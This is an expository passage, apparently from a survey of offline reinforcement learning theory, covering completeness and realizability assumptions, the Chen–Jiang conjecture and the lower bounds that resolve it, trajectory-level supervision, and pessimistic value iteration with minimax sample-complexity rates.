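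Such numbers depend heavily on the proof. For the same minimax variant, the later paper *Q∗ Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) proves a bound with (1−γ)² in place of (1−γ)⁴, which reduces 2 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10⁶ for the same inputs. It also replaces the maximum density ratio with the average squared ratio, which is never larger.

The improvement comes from a more direct route from Bellman errors to lost return. The older analysis pays one factor of 1/(1−γ) when errors accumulate over successive updates, and another when the learner turns inaccurate values into a policy. Since n grows with the square of the required accuracy, two factors become four. Xie and Jiang instead use an inequality for the policy π_f that takes the highest-valued action under f:

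J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ ( E_{d^π*}[Tf − f] + E_{d^π_f}[f − Tf] ) / (1−γ)

It contains only one such factor, and the minimax variant controls the errors on its right-hand side. FQI does not control them, because it makes f_k close to Tf_{k−1} rather than to Tf_k.

Both bounds assume that the conditions on F and G hold exactly. When they hold only approximately, an additional error remains no matter how large n is. Xie and Jiang's bound multiplies the typical size of the approximation error by 2√(2C)/(1−γ), which is about 89 for C = 10 and γ = 0.9. So if the second class misses some update by 1% of the maximum value, the guarantee allows a loss of 89% of the maximum return. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees very little for classes that are only nearly complete.

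### Where completeness comes from

Completeness is easiest to obtain from a class of models. Suppose the learner has a finite set M of candidate models of the decision process, one of which is correct. Let F contain the optimal value function of each model, and let G contain every function obtained by applying any model's Bellman operator to any function in F. Then F contains the true Q*, and G contains the true Bellman update of every function in F.

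G has at most |M|² members, so ln|F| + ln|G| is at most 3 ln|M|. Chen and Jiang conclude that the minimax method succeeds with the same order of data as before, with |M| in place of |F|. A class of models therefore needs only realizability. With a million models, the combined log term is at most about 41, but G can contain 10¹² functions, so the result limits the data needed without providing a practical algorithm. Realizability is also a much stronger assumption for models than for value functions. A correct model of septic shock would have to predict all 14 readings, including details that make no difference to treatment.

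Completeness can also come from the structure of the process. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features of the state and action. Every Bellman update is then linear in the same features, so the class of linear functions is complete. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) notes that this class can be complete even when the MDP is not linear. In an extreme case from Jiang and Xie's survey, rewards are zero everywhere, and the class of functions that ignore the state is complete however complicated the transitions are.

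Suppose the states are divided into groups, and F contains all piecewise-constant functions, those with a single value within each group for each action. Chen and Jiang show that F is complete if and only if the grouping is a bisimulation. In a bisimulation, any two states in the same group have the same reward for each action and the same probability of moving to each group, so the groups themselves form a Markov decision process.

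If the grouping is a bisimulation, two states in a group always have equal updates, so Tf is also constant within groups. The converse also holds. For example, suppose the groups are mild, moderate and severe illness, and that under the same treatment and with the same immediate reward, some moderate patients become severely ill within an hour with probability 0.4 and others with probability 0.1. F contains the function that is 1 in the severe group and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, that function's update differs by 0.27 between the two kinds of moderate patient, so F does not contain the update.

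Realizability requires only that states in a group have the same Q*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 and then ends has the same value as one that gives nothing now and a reward of 1 in the next step. Grouping them preserves realizability, but the grouping is not a bisimulation because their immediate rewards differ.

### A tournament between candidate functions

Completeness is unnecessary for piecewise-constant classes. With such a class, the regression in FQI averages the targets within each group of state-action pairs that share a value, and averaging cannot increase the largest gap between two functions. The Bellman update shrinks that gap to at most γ times its size, so the combined step does too. If F contains Q* and every group has unlimited data, repeated steps converge to Q*.

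*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) extends this to arbitrary finite classes. Rounding the values of all candidates and grouping the state-action pairs on which every candidate is constant could create far too many groups, up to 100¹⁰⁰⁰ with 100 possible values and 1,000 candidates. Using only two candidates produces at most 100² = 10,000 groups, regardless of the number of states.

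The algorithm is therefore a tournament. For each candidate f and each rival f′, it puts two state-action pairs in the same group if f has the same rounded value on both and so does f′. It then computes the targets from f, averages them within each group, and measures how far f is from those averages. Each candidate's score is its largest distance over all rivals, and the candidate with the lowest score wins.

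Q* does well in every comparison because a grouping based on Q* can represent it and the Bellman update leaves it unchanged. A poor candidate does badly when compared with Q*. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may be meaningless, but they cannot offset a candidate's poor result against Q*. In the two-state process, the misleading function's rounded values put the two states in separate groups. The averaged targets are 1.8 in both groups, which reveals the error that FQI misses.

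The tournament needs far more data in the worst case. Its sample bound, up to logarithmic factors, is

n = O( C² ln(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) )

For the earlier inputs, this is 2 × 10¹⁵. One factor of 1/ε² comes from ordinary sampling error and the other from the number of groups.

C also has a stricter meaning here. The data must contain every action in every state with at least a minimum probability, and C must bound every transition probability relative to μ, as in pushforward concentrability. These conditions are needed because grouping state-action pairs mixes their transitions. Errors then spread as they would in an artificial process, which may reach states in proportions that no real policy produces. A bound on every transition probability still holds after this mixing, but a bound on the occupancies of real policies may not. Xie and Jiang construct a simple process in which the tournament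 fails under the usual coverage condition. Their result therefore leaves open Chen and Jiang's conjecture that realizability and ordinary coverage are not enough.

Comparing all pairs is impractical for a class of millions of functions, but it suits the choice between a few trained ones. An analyst might run FQI with 20 different network designs and need to choose one result. Computing L(f; f) on held-out data would bring back the variance problem. The tournament needs only 400 comparisons, though it requires one of the 20 functions to be close to Q*.

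### Classes of density ratios

Another substitute for completeness removes the square that causes the double-sampling problem. For a candidate f and a weight function w, consider the average over the data of

w(s, a) × (r + γ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) − f(s, a))

Random differences between next states now cancel on average, so there is no variance term to subtract. If w is the density ratio w_π, the expected value is the average of Tf − f under d^π, which appears in the inequality for lost return.

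In their comparison of approximation schemes, Xie and Jiang turn this into an algorithm called MABO. It uses a class W of weight functions and picks the f in F that minimizes the largest absolute weighted average of the Bellman error over W. F must contain Q*, and for each f in F, W must contain the density ratio of the policy that f recommends. With C = 10 for the weights in W and the other inputs unchanged, MABO's sample bound is also about 2 × 10⁶.

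Without suitable weights, positive and negative errors could cancel under μ but not under a policy that mostly visits states with positive errors. Cancellation under d^π is harmless. In the drug example, the compressed candidate passes the test because its errors of 0.25 in the two later states have opposite signs and equal weight. Its value for the first hour is correct, and its errors can't lead to a wrong decision because there is only one action.

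W is hard to choose because density ratios depend on the unknown transitions as well as on the data, and some may be infinite. Xie and Jiang weaken the requirement by showing that suitable linear combinations of functions in W are enough. For a small table, W can contain one function for each state-action pair that equals 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere, even if none of these functions is a density ratio.

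*Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares density-ratio realizability with alternatives such as completeness. Neither of these two assumptions implies the other. A realizable class of models implies density-ratio realizability, because each model determines every policy's occupancy, but the converse is false. Whether W is easier to specify than a complete F therefore depends on what the designer knows about the process.

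Density ratios can also fix the iterative method. Van der Laan and Kallus attribute the divergence to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The Bellman update shrinks the largest gap between functions, while regression controls the average squared gap under μ, so the two steps together may not shrink either gap. For a fixed policy, they weight each record by a density ratio so that the regression measures error in the states the policy visits. In the two-state process, a policy that starts in state 1 spends 10% of its discounted time there and 90% in state 2. With these weights, each round multiplies θ by about 0.92 instead of 1.08, and the estimates converge to zero.

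Their proof requires a convex class, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed size. It also assumes the policy is given, but in policy learning the right weights depend on the policy still being learned. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) addresses this for a version of FQI that uses a smoothed maximum over actions. Reweighting makes the updates converge once they are close to the solution, and gradually reducing the smoothing extends the result to any starting point.

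## Why good coverage and a correct function class are not enough

The methods that avoid completeness all require something else, such as a class of density ratios or a stricter kind of coverage. In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that, given only a finite C and a class F that contains Q*, no algorithm can learn a good policy from a number of samples polynomial in C, ln|F|, 1/(1−γ), 1/ε and 1/δ.

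The corresponding assumptions are enough in supervised learning, where regression succeeds if the data are representative and the class contains the right function. The conjecture therefore implies that offline reinforcement learning is statistically harder than supervised learning. Examples where FQI diverges do not show this, because a different algorithm may succeed on the same data, as minimising L(f; f) did in the two-state process.

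### Proofs that could not work

Chen and Jiang could not prove the conjecture, but they showed that two natural ways of proving it must fail.

Most lower bounds use a large family of environments, like the |A|^H trees that differ only in the position of the good leaf. But an algorithm can treat the family as a class of candidate models, and realizability is enough to learn from such a class with a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of its size. A proof of the conjecture therefore needs a family so large that even its logarithm is unmanageable, while F stays small.

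Another approach is to hide the states from the learner and reveal only the values that the functions in F give them, which Chen and Jiang call a state's value profile. FQI uses no other information about the states. Sutton and Barto's textbook uses this approach to construct two small processes that produce the same data but give the same function different Bellman errors. However, their function class does not contain Q*. Chen and Jiang prove that if the class contains Q* and the data contain every state-action pair often enough, the learner can merge all states that share a profile. Merged states have the same Q*, so planning in a model of the merged process gives a good policy. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of states, so a small process with good coverage cannot be a counterexample.

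A counterexample also needs random transitions, because with deterministic ones, minimising L(f; f) succeeds with realizability and a finite C.

### Lower bounds for linear value functions

The first strong negative results concerned linear value functions and feature coverage. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved the lower bound of order (d/2)^H samples that Che reports, for d features and H steps. Their theorem concerns policy evaluation and holds even when the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix is 1/d, the largest possible for feature vectors of length at most 1.

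Let k = d/2. Each step has k ordinary states and one special state. Action 1 always leads to the special state of the next step. Action 2 leads from each ordinary state to its counterpart in the next step, and from each special state to the next one. The data contain all ordinary states and both actions equally often, but never a special state.

Each ordinary state-action pair has its own feature. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the k vectors for action 1 in the ordinary states, divided by √k to give it length 1. Action 1 has the same value in all k ordinary states, so by linearity the special state's value is √k times as large. Since action 1 leads to the next special state, values grow by a factor of √k with each step back from the end.

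In the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of 1 or −1, whose average is 0 in the first case and k^(−H/2) in the second. The policy starts in the first special state, where its value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. All other recorded rewards are zero in both cases, so the learner can only distinguish the cases by detecting the difference in the average last-step reward, which takes on the order of k^H samples. With 20 features (k = 10) and ten steps, the difference is 1/100,000 and detecting it takes on the order of ten billion samples. The process has only 110 states, and the problem would be easy if the dataset included the special states.

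Wang and colleagues extend the result to policy learning by adding an initial choice between two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, and the other enters the hard process, so choosing well requires knowing the value of the hard process.

With discounting, the problem can be unsolvable even with unlimited data. Amortila, Jiang and Xie proved this in 2020 with a two-state process. In one such process, state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2, which gives an unknown reward forever. If state 2 has value θ, state 1 has value γθ, so a single feature, equal to γ in state 1 and 1 in state 2, represents both values exactly. Suppose the data contain only state 1. The Bellman equation there is γθ = 0 + γθ, which holds for every θ. For γ = 0.9, the feature matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.81, so feature coverage is good, but no amount of this data determines θ.

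In both cases, better data would solve the problem. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2021) lets the learner choose the best possible set of state-action pairs in advance and shows it the exact reward and transition probabilities at each of them. Even so, the number of pairs it needs can grow roughly as (1/(1−γ))^d.

In the construction for policy learning, one safe action in the start state gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the process. The other actions are vectors a of length at most 1 with no negative coordinates. Their effects depend on a hidden vector w of length 1. With probability (a·w)/γ, capped at 1, action a leads to an intermediate state where the same vectors are available again. Otherwise the process ends. In half of the environments, these actions never give any reward. In the other half, they give a reward of a·w − γ whenever this is positive,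 and the value of a is exactly a·w. The best vector then has value 1, twice that of the safe action.

The two kinds of environment differ only for actions very close to w. A dataset chosen in advance must therefore include an action near every possible w, which requires a number of actions exponential in d. An online learner can work out w from the transition probabilities of d actions and then test w itself. For d = 21 and γ = 0.99, Zanette's bound is over 200 billion pairs for the offline learner, while the online learner needs 22 policies.

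None of these results settles the conjecture, because C is infinite in all of them and the failures could still be due to poor coverage. The data in the first two examples leave out states that policies visit. In Zanette's example, the start state has infinitely many actions and a policy can choose any one of them with certainty, so C is infinite for every data distribution.

### Two families with the same averages

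Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their environments have a start state, N intermediate states, and four end states, W, X, Y and Z, each of which leads back to itself. Only the first decision matters. Action 1 leads to W, and action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of the intermediate states. The paper calls the states in this subset planted, and it calls the other intermediate states, which no policy can reach, unplanted.

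A planted state leads to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The reward per step is 1 in X, 0 in Y and α/β in Z. Planted and unplanted states have the same value because α × 1 = β × (α/β), so the choice of the hidden subset does not affect Q*.

The environments form two families, which differ in α, β and the share θ of intermediate states that are planted. The reward at W is 3γ/8 per step in both families.

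| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted states, θ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Planted state leads to X, α | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unplanted state leads to Z, β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z, α/β | 1/3 | 1 |
| Overall frequency of X, θα | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Overall frequency of Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Overall frequency of Z, (1−θ)β | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 1, in units of γ²/(1−γ) | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2, in units of γ²/(1−γ) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
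| Best first action | 1 | 2 |

The wrong first action costs γ²/8 of the largest possible return, or about 10% for γ = 0.9.

One eighth of the data comes from the start state, half from the intermediate states and three eighths from W, X and Y, split equally among the states in each group and between the two actions. Each action in the start state makes up 1/16 of the data, and a policy can take it with certainty, so the density ratio there is at most 16. The same is true for W, X and Y. Each action in an intermediate state makes up 1/(4N) of the data, and a policy reaches any particular planted state with probability at most 4/N, so the ratio is again at most 16. The data includes no actions taken in Z, but this does not affect C, because only unplanted states lead to Z and no policy reaches them. So C, measured step by step, is at most 16 for any N.

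F contains only two functions: f₁, which is Q* for every environment in family 1, and f₂, which is Q* for every environment in family 2. Later actions have no effect, so f₁ and f₂ are also the value functions of every policy in their families. F therefore satisfies a much stronger condition than realizability. But the number of possible planted subsets grows exponentially with N, so the logarithm of the number of environments is proportional to N, as Chen and Jiang's argument about classes of models requires.

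The learner has to find out which family its environment belongs to. The recorded rewards do not help, because they are the same in both families and do not include the reward in Z. The frequencies of X, Y and Z after an intermediate state are also the same in both.

Checking the Bellman equation does not help either. In family 1, with values in units of 1/(1−γ), the wrong function f₂ gives every intermediate state the value γ/2. Its correct Bellman update is γ/4 in planted states and 3γ/4 in unplanted ones, which averages to γ/2, so the errors cancel. The same happens for f₁ in family 2. If FQI starts from either function, it stays there in every environment of both families, even with unlimited data.

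### Seeing the same state twice

An algorithm that looks at individual states can do better only if some states appear more than once in the data. If there are two independent records from the same intermediate state, the distribution of the pair of next states differs between the families, even though the learner does not know whether the state is planted.

| Next states in the two records | Family 1 | Family 2 |
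|---|---|---|
| X and X | 1/32 | 2/32 |
| Z and Z | 9/32 | 6/32 |
| Y and Y | 10/32 | 8/32 |
| X and Y | 6/32 | 4/32 |
| Z and Y | 6/32 | 12/32 |

For example, seeing two X's requires a planted state that leads to X twice. This has probability θα², which is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 in family 1 and 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 in family 2. Such pairs are the double samples that Baird's method needs, and here the learner gets them only by chance.

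Records of action 2 in the start state have the same limitation. Each one identifies a planted state, but this is useful only if the same state also appears in another record. If that other record shows what follows the state, the learner observes α directly.

In a large state space, two records rarely share a state. If n records are spread evenly over N states, the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/(2N), so the learner can expect few matches until n is around √N. With a million records and a trillion states, the expected number of matching pairs is 0.5.

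The formal proof compares the datasets of each family, averaged over all planted subsets, with those of a reference process in which every intermediate state leads to X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. It uses the χ² divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Foster and colleagues conclude that if n is at most (S−5)^(1/3)/20, where S is the total number of states, the probability of any event differs by at most 1/2 between the two families' averaged datasets. For any algorithm, there is then at least one environment in which its expected loss is at least a quarter of the gap between the two actions.

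The learner therefore needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, and the pair count suggests that these environments actually require closer to √S. The septic shock example has 10¹⁴ possible readings, each of which is a state. With that many states, the theorem rules out reliable learning from about 2,300 records or fewer, and the pair count suggests a threshold near ten million.

S can be arbitrarily large while C stays at 16 and |F| at 2, so no bound polynomial in the conjecture's quantities can hold. The theorem is also stronger than the conjecture, which Chen and Jiang stated only for learners that observe states through their value profiles alone. All intermediate states have the same profile, so such a learner could not distinguish the families. Chen and Jiang's result about merging states does not apply, because the data contain no actions taken in Z.

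Foster and colleagues note that the construction also works with a horizon of only three steps, and that it is a linear problem with only two features, f₁ and f₂. An online learner could try action 2 repeatedly and average the returns. The number of attempts needed would not depend on S, so the advantage of online over offline learning can be arbitrarily large.

The theorem is consistent with the positive results that use stronger assumptions. The Bellman update of f₂ in a family 1 environment depends on which states are planted, so a complete class would need a separate function for every subset of states that could be planted. Then ln|F| would be at least about 0.69N, and the sample bound for FQI would grow in proportion to the number of states. A similar problem arises for a class of density ratios, because the ratio for action 2 is zero exactly on the unplanted states. Pushforward concentrability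 fails because some recorded transitions lead to Z, which has zero probability under μ.

### When the data cover too much

The unplanted states make the problem hard even though no policy visits them. If the data contained only planted states, X would follow a fraction α of them, and a few dozen records would be enough. The learner cannot discard the records of unplanted states because it does not know which states are unplanted. Foster and colleagues use the term over-coverage for data like these, and call it strong when the data include states that no policy can reach.

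Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem in which μ is a mixture of distributions that policies actually produce. They do so because strong over-coverage might seem artificial, since a hospital's records contain only patients who turned up. Simply making the unplanted states reachable would not work, because policies would then reach Z fairly often, a finite C would force the data to include Z, and the reward there would reveal the family.

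The solution is to use L layers of intermediate states, each with its own planted subset. Action 2 in the start state leads directly to X or Y half the time. Otherwise, it nearly always leads to a planted or unplanted state in one of the layers, with each layer half as likely as the one before. Planted states lead to X or Y, as before. Unplanted states lead to Y or to a planted state in the next layer, and only unplanted states in the last layer lead to Z. The probability of reaching Z therefore shrinks roughly as 2^(−L), and a dataset much smaller than 2^L will probably not contain Z.

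Without the reward in Z, the learner cannot work out the value of the last layer. Without that, it cannot work out the value of the layer before, and so on back to the start. The data come from the first two time steps of a policy that chooses both actions equally often, which gives a C of at most 32L. For any C of at least 64, the number of samples needed is at least on the order of

min{ S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }

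For C = 640 and γ = 0.95, the last two terms both equal 2²⁰, or about a million. The bound has this order if the state space is large enough to make the first term at least as large. Polynomial learning is therefore still impossible, but the proof now requires C and the horizon to grow as well.

In weak over-coverage, policies can reach every recorded state, but the data mix states that are reachable at different times. For example, an unplanted state in the third layer can come directly after the start state, but never after a state in the second layer. The tuples do not include this history, so planted and unplanted states are mixed together in the learner's data.

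### Whether whole trajectories help

Hospitals usually know which records belong to the same patient and the order in which they occurred. The two theorems instead assume data made up of separate tuples, and Foster and colleagues left open whether having whole trajectories would remove the difficulty.

In the layered environments, actions after the first have no effect, so the learner can average the returns of all trajectories that begin with action 2 and compare the result with the known value of action 1. It does not need to identify the planted states.

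*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives a negative answer to the open question for policy evaluation. Even with whole trajectories, a finite C and a class that contains the value function of the policy being evaluated, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. The paper also shows how to convert any hard example with data from a real policy into one with trajectory data, so trajectories give no general advantage under these assumptions.

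Their explanation is that the relevant coverage is in an aggregated process, not the real one. The aggregated process merges states on which each function in F takes the same value, and averages their transitions over the data. In the first construction of Foster and colleagues, all intermediate states are merged. Action 2 then leads to Z with probability 3/8, but the data contain no actions taken in Z, so C is infinite in the aggregated process.

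In the layered construction, a real trajectory passes through at most two layers, because an unplanted state leads only to planted ones. The aggregated process does not distinguish planted from unplanted states, so it can pass through all L layers. It reaches Z by this route with probability 1/(8(L+1)), while each action in Z makes up only 2^(−L)/16 of the data. With 20 layers, the density ratio is at least about 100,000 in the aggregated process, compared with at most 640 in the real one.

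Trajectories do help if every policy's value function is linear in known features. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári proved in 2024 that a learner can then find a near-optimal policy from a number of trajectories polynomial in the number of features, the horizon, C and 1/ε, regardless of the size of the state space. Separate tuples are not enough under the same assumptions, because both constructions by Foster and colleagues satisfy them with two features.

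The proof relies on an earlier result by Weisz and colleagues about states in which all actions have nearly the same value. If a fixed policy acts in those states and the learner skips each stretch of them by treating it as a single step, the rest of the process is approximately a linear MDP, for which linear functions are complete. With whole trajectories, the learner can add up the rewards along each skipped stretch and see where it ends. Separate tuples do not link the state before a stretch to the state after it. Averaging returns works in the layered environments because the learner can skip every state after the first.

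*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Finite-Horizon Offline RL* extends the positive result to policy evaluation. This is compatible with the negative result of Jia and colleagues, who assume only that F contains the value function of the one policy being evaluated. The positive results require linearity for all policies, which is a strong condition. Tkachuk and colleagues leave open whether a computationally efficient algorithm exists.

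### One label for a whole trajectory

Trajectory records can also contain less information than tuples. A dataset may give only a final result, such as whether a patient recovered or a proof was correct, with no rewards for individual steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much this reduces the efficiency of offline learning.

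They first assume that the objective is still the sum of H rewards between 0 and 1, and that each trajectory has one noisy label whose expected value is that sum. If the data cover the optimal policy well, on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories are enough for a loss of at most ε, up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding lower bound when the reward is observed at every step is of order H³/ε². The upper bound assumes completeness as well as realizability, so it does not contradict the theorems of Foster and colleagues.

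The hard case behind the H⁴ bound has deterministic transitions, one state per step and two actions. Suppose the better action at each step raises the expected reward by Δ, and the label is always either 0 or H. The label's variance is of order H², so detecting an effect of Δ takes on the order of H²/Δ² trajectories. Choosing the worse action at every step lowers the expected return by HΔ. For this loss to be about ε, Δ must be about ε/H, so the number of trajectories is of order H⁴/ε².

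Ren and Xie show that, under a standard model of how people choose, labels that record only which of two trajectories a person preferred give the same dependence on H and on coverage as numerical labels. The constants depend on the choice model and on the range of possible returns.

The problem is much worse when the objective is the probability that every step succeeds. Suppose each of H steps has one correct action out of two, and the label is 1 only if all H choices are correct. If the data come from random choices, each action appears half the time at every step, so C is only 2. But a random trajectory succeeds with probability 2^(−H), and every failure gets the same label. Ren and Xie prove that under this objective, getting the expected loss below 1/8 can require at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, or about 262,000 for 20 steps. If the records showed which steps had succeeded, a single trajectory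 would reveal the correct sequence.

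## Pessimism and the number of samples it needs

The negative results of Foster and colleagues depend on a state space so large that states rarely repeat in the data. When there are few states, the learner can use the class of all value tables, which automatically satisfies realizability and completeness. The remaining difficulty is that the data cover some actions much better than others.

Suppose a hospital has used drug A 1,000 times with an average reward of 0.9, and drug B once with a reward of 1. A greedy rule, which picks the drug with the higher average, chooses B because of one patient. If B works half the time, then with a single record of B the rule wrongly chooses it with probability 1/2, and the expected loss is about 0.2 even if the hospital collects more records of A.

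More actions make this worse, because the greedy rule picks whichever rarely sampled action happened to get the highest rewards. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that the rule's expected loss can be close to 0.3 however large the dataset is, even when the best action makes up over 90% of the data.

The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them. With rewards between 0 and 1, |A| actions and N(a) records of action a, Hoeffding's inequality gives the penalty

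b(a) = √( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

With probability at least 1−δ, every true mean is then within b(a) of its average, so the average minus b(a) is a lower confidence bound. For δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.047 for drug A and 1.48 for drug B. The lower bounds are about 0.85 for A and −0.48 for B, so the rule chooses A.

Let r(a) be the true mean of action a, r̂(a) its average in the data, and â the action with the highest lower bound. Then for any action a,

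r(a) − r(â) ≤ r(a) − (r̂(â) − b(â)) ≤ r(a) − (r̂(a) − b(a)) ≤ 2b(a)

The first step holds because the true mean of â is at least its lower bound, the second because no action has a higher lower bound than â, and the third because r̂(a) is at least r(a) − b(a). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality folklore. The bound doesn't include the penalty of the chosen action, so having few records of the alternatives doesn't loosen it. Since the best action has about n/C* of the n records, the loss is at most of order √(C* ln(|A|/δ)/n).

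### Value iteration with lower confidence bounds

Value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB) extends this rule to sequences of decisions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume known rewards between 0 and 1. Their version works as follows:

1. Count the records N(s, a) of each state-action pair, and let P̂(s′ | s, a) be the share of them that led to s′.
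2. Start with V(s) = 0 in every state.
3. For every pair, compute Q(s, a) = max{ r(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P̂(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − b(s, a), 0 }.
4. Set V(s) to the highest Q(s, a) in each state and go back to step 3.
5. After about ln(n/(1−γ))/(1−γ) rounds, output the policy that takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) in each state.

The simplest penalty, which Rashidinejad and colleagues use, is

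b(s, a) = √( L / N(s, a) ) / (1−γ)

where L is a constant times a logarithm. The factor 1/(1−γ) is there because values can be that large. For γ = 0.95 and L = 10, the penalty is 0.2 for a pair with 100,000 records and 2 for one with 1,000. Li and colleagues cap the penalty at 1/(1−γ), so a pair that never appears in the data gets the value zero, the lowest possible. The policy chooses such an action only if every other action in that state also has the value zero.

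The error analysis assumes that every penalty is at least as large as the estimation error it covers, which holds with high probability. VI-LCB then never overestimates the value of its own policy. As Jiang and Xie explain, the proof is by induction. The values start at zero, which is no more than any policy achieves. Lowering the inputs to the Bellman update never raises its outputs, and the penalty offsets any error in P̂, so the values never exceed the policy's true value in any round.

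The loss relative to a comparison policy π is therefore at most J(π) minus the learner's own low estimate. At each pair that π visits, one update can be too low by at most 2b(s, a), once for the penalty and once for the error in P̂. Adding these shortfalls along the path of π gives, apart from a small term for stopping after finitely many rounds,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 E_{d^π}[b(s, a)] / (1−γ)

where π̂ is the learned policy. The average is over the occupancy of π alone, so penalties on pairs that π never visits have no effect.

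For π = π*, the definition of C* guarantees at least about n d^π*(s, a)/C* records of each pair. Substituting this into the penalty and averaging over S states gives a loss of order √(S C* L/n)/(1−γ)². Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes n of order S C* L/((1−γ)⁴ε²). This argument ignores the dependence between V and the records used to update it.

### The minimax rate

Li and colleagues reduce the power of 1/(1−γ) to three, from five in the earlier guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues, and prove that no algorithm can do better. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of records needed is

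n = S C* / ((1−γ)³ε²)

Here ε is in units of return. With S = 1,000, C* = 5, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the rate is 4 × 10⁷. The largest possible return is 20, so ε = 1 allows a loss of 5% of that maximum.

A family of environments shows where the third power of 1/(1−γ) comes from. A patient arrives in one of S equally likely states and gets either a familiar drug or a doubtful one. The doubtful drug leads to a reward of 1 in every later step with probability 1/2+α or 1/2−α, and otherwise to none. The familiar drug does so with probability exactly 1/2. Choosing wrongly in every state lowers the expected return by about α/(1−γ), so the learner has to detect an α of about ε(1−γ). This takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε²) records of the doubtful drug in each arrival state. But arrivals make up only a fraction 1−γ of the occupancy, so with a coefficient of C*, records of the doubtful drug in a given arrival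 state may make up only (1−γ)/(S C*) of the data. Dividing the number of records needed by this fraction gives a total sample size on the order of S C*/((1−γ)³ε²).

The number of actions affects only the logarithms, because the optimal policy needs just one action per state. The learner also does not need an accurate model. With a million states and four actions, a model has 4 × 10¹² transition probabilities to estimate, but the rate gives only 4 × 10¹⁰ samples when the other inputs are as above.

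The upper and lower bounds match in order, but their constants are far apart. The lower bound applies only to ε up to 1/(42(1−γ)), or about 0.48 here. For ε = 0.4, the rate without constants is 2.5 × 10⁸. With δ = 0.05 and the constants that Li and colleagues give, which they call conservative, the lower bound rules out reliable learning from fewer than about 10,000 records, while the upper bound guarantees success only from about 4 × 10¹⁶. The result shows how the requirement grows with S, C* and the horizon, but a hospital cannot use it to determine whether its dataset is large enough.

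### How the bounds met

Jin, Yang and Wang introduced pessimistic value iteration in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). The method subtracts the bonus that online algorithms often add to rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. For linear MDPs with d features and H steps, their upper bound on the loss exceeded their lower bound by a factor of dH. In *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022), Yin, Duan and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the method giving every record equal weight, however variable its outcome.

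Rashidinejad and colleagues linked the loss to C* and proved that VI-LCB succeeds with on the order of S C*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) samples. For the inputs above, this is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ samples, 400 times as many as the optimal rate gives. They also proved a lower bound that grows with the third power of 1/(1−γ) instead of the fifth, so the main open question was how the required number of samples depends on the horizon.

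Li and colleagues removed one of the two extra factors by using all the records in every round of value iteration. The earlier analysis used separate records for each round, so that V was independent of the data used to update it. With 4 × 10⁷ records and γ = 0.95, that means splitting them into about 350 parts. Reusing the records makes V depend on them, so Li and colleagues compare V with a version computed without the records from one state.

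They removed the other factor by replacing the Hoeffding penalty with one based on Bernstein's inequality. Its main term is √(L Var(V)/N(s, a)), where Var(V) is the estimated variance of the next state's value. The Hoeffding penalty is large enough to cover a variance of 1/(1−γ)² at each of about 1/(1−γ) steps. But the variances along a path add up to roughly the variance of the whole return, which is at most 1/(1−γ)².

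A variant of Q-learning had already achieved a sample requirement that scales with the third power of 1/(1−γ), but only for datasets larger than about S C*/(1−γ)⁵. Li and colleagues' result has no such threshold. According to Chen and colleagues, it is still unknown whether methods that don't model the transitions can be optimal at every sample size while using less memory than methods that do.

### Expert data and imitation

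If C* = 1, the data distribution is the optimal policy's occupancy, and a learner could copy the actions in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues ask whether a pessimistic learner does as well as an imitator on such data without being told that they came from an expert.

With a single state and a single decision, no single penalty setting makes the lower-confidence rule optimal both when C* is below 2 and when it is above 2. If C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data, and picking the most common action fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n. The lower-confidence rule guarantees only a loss of about √(C*/n). A very large penalty would make it pick the most common action too, but it would then do badly when C* is above 2.

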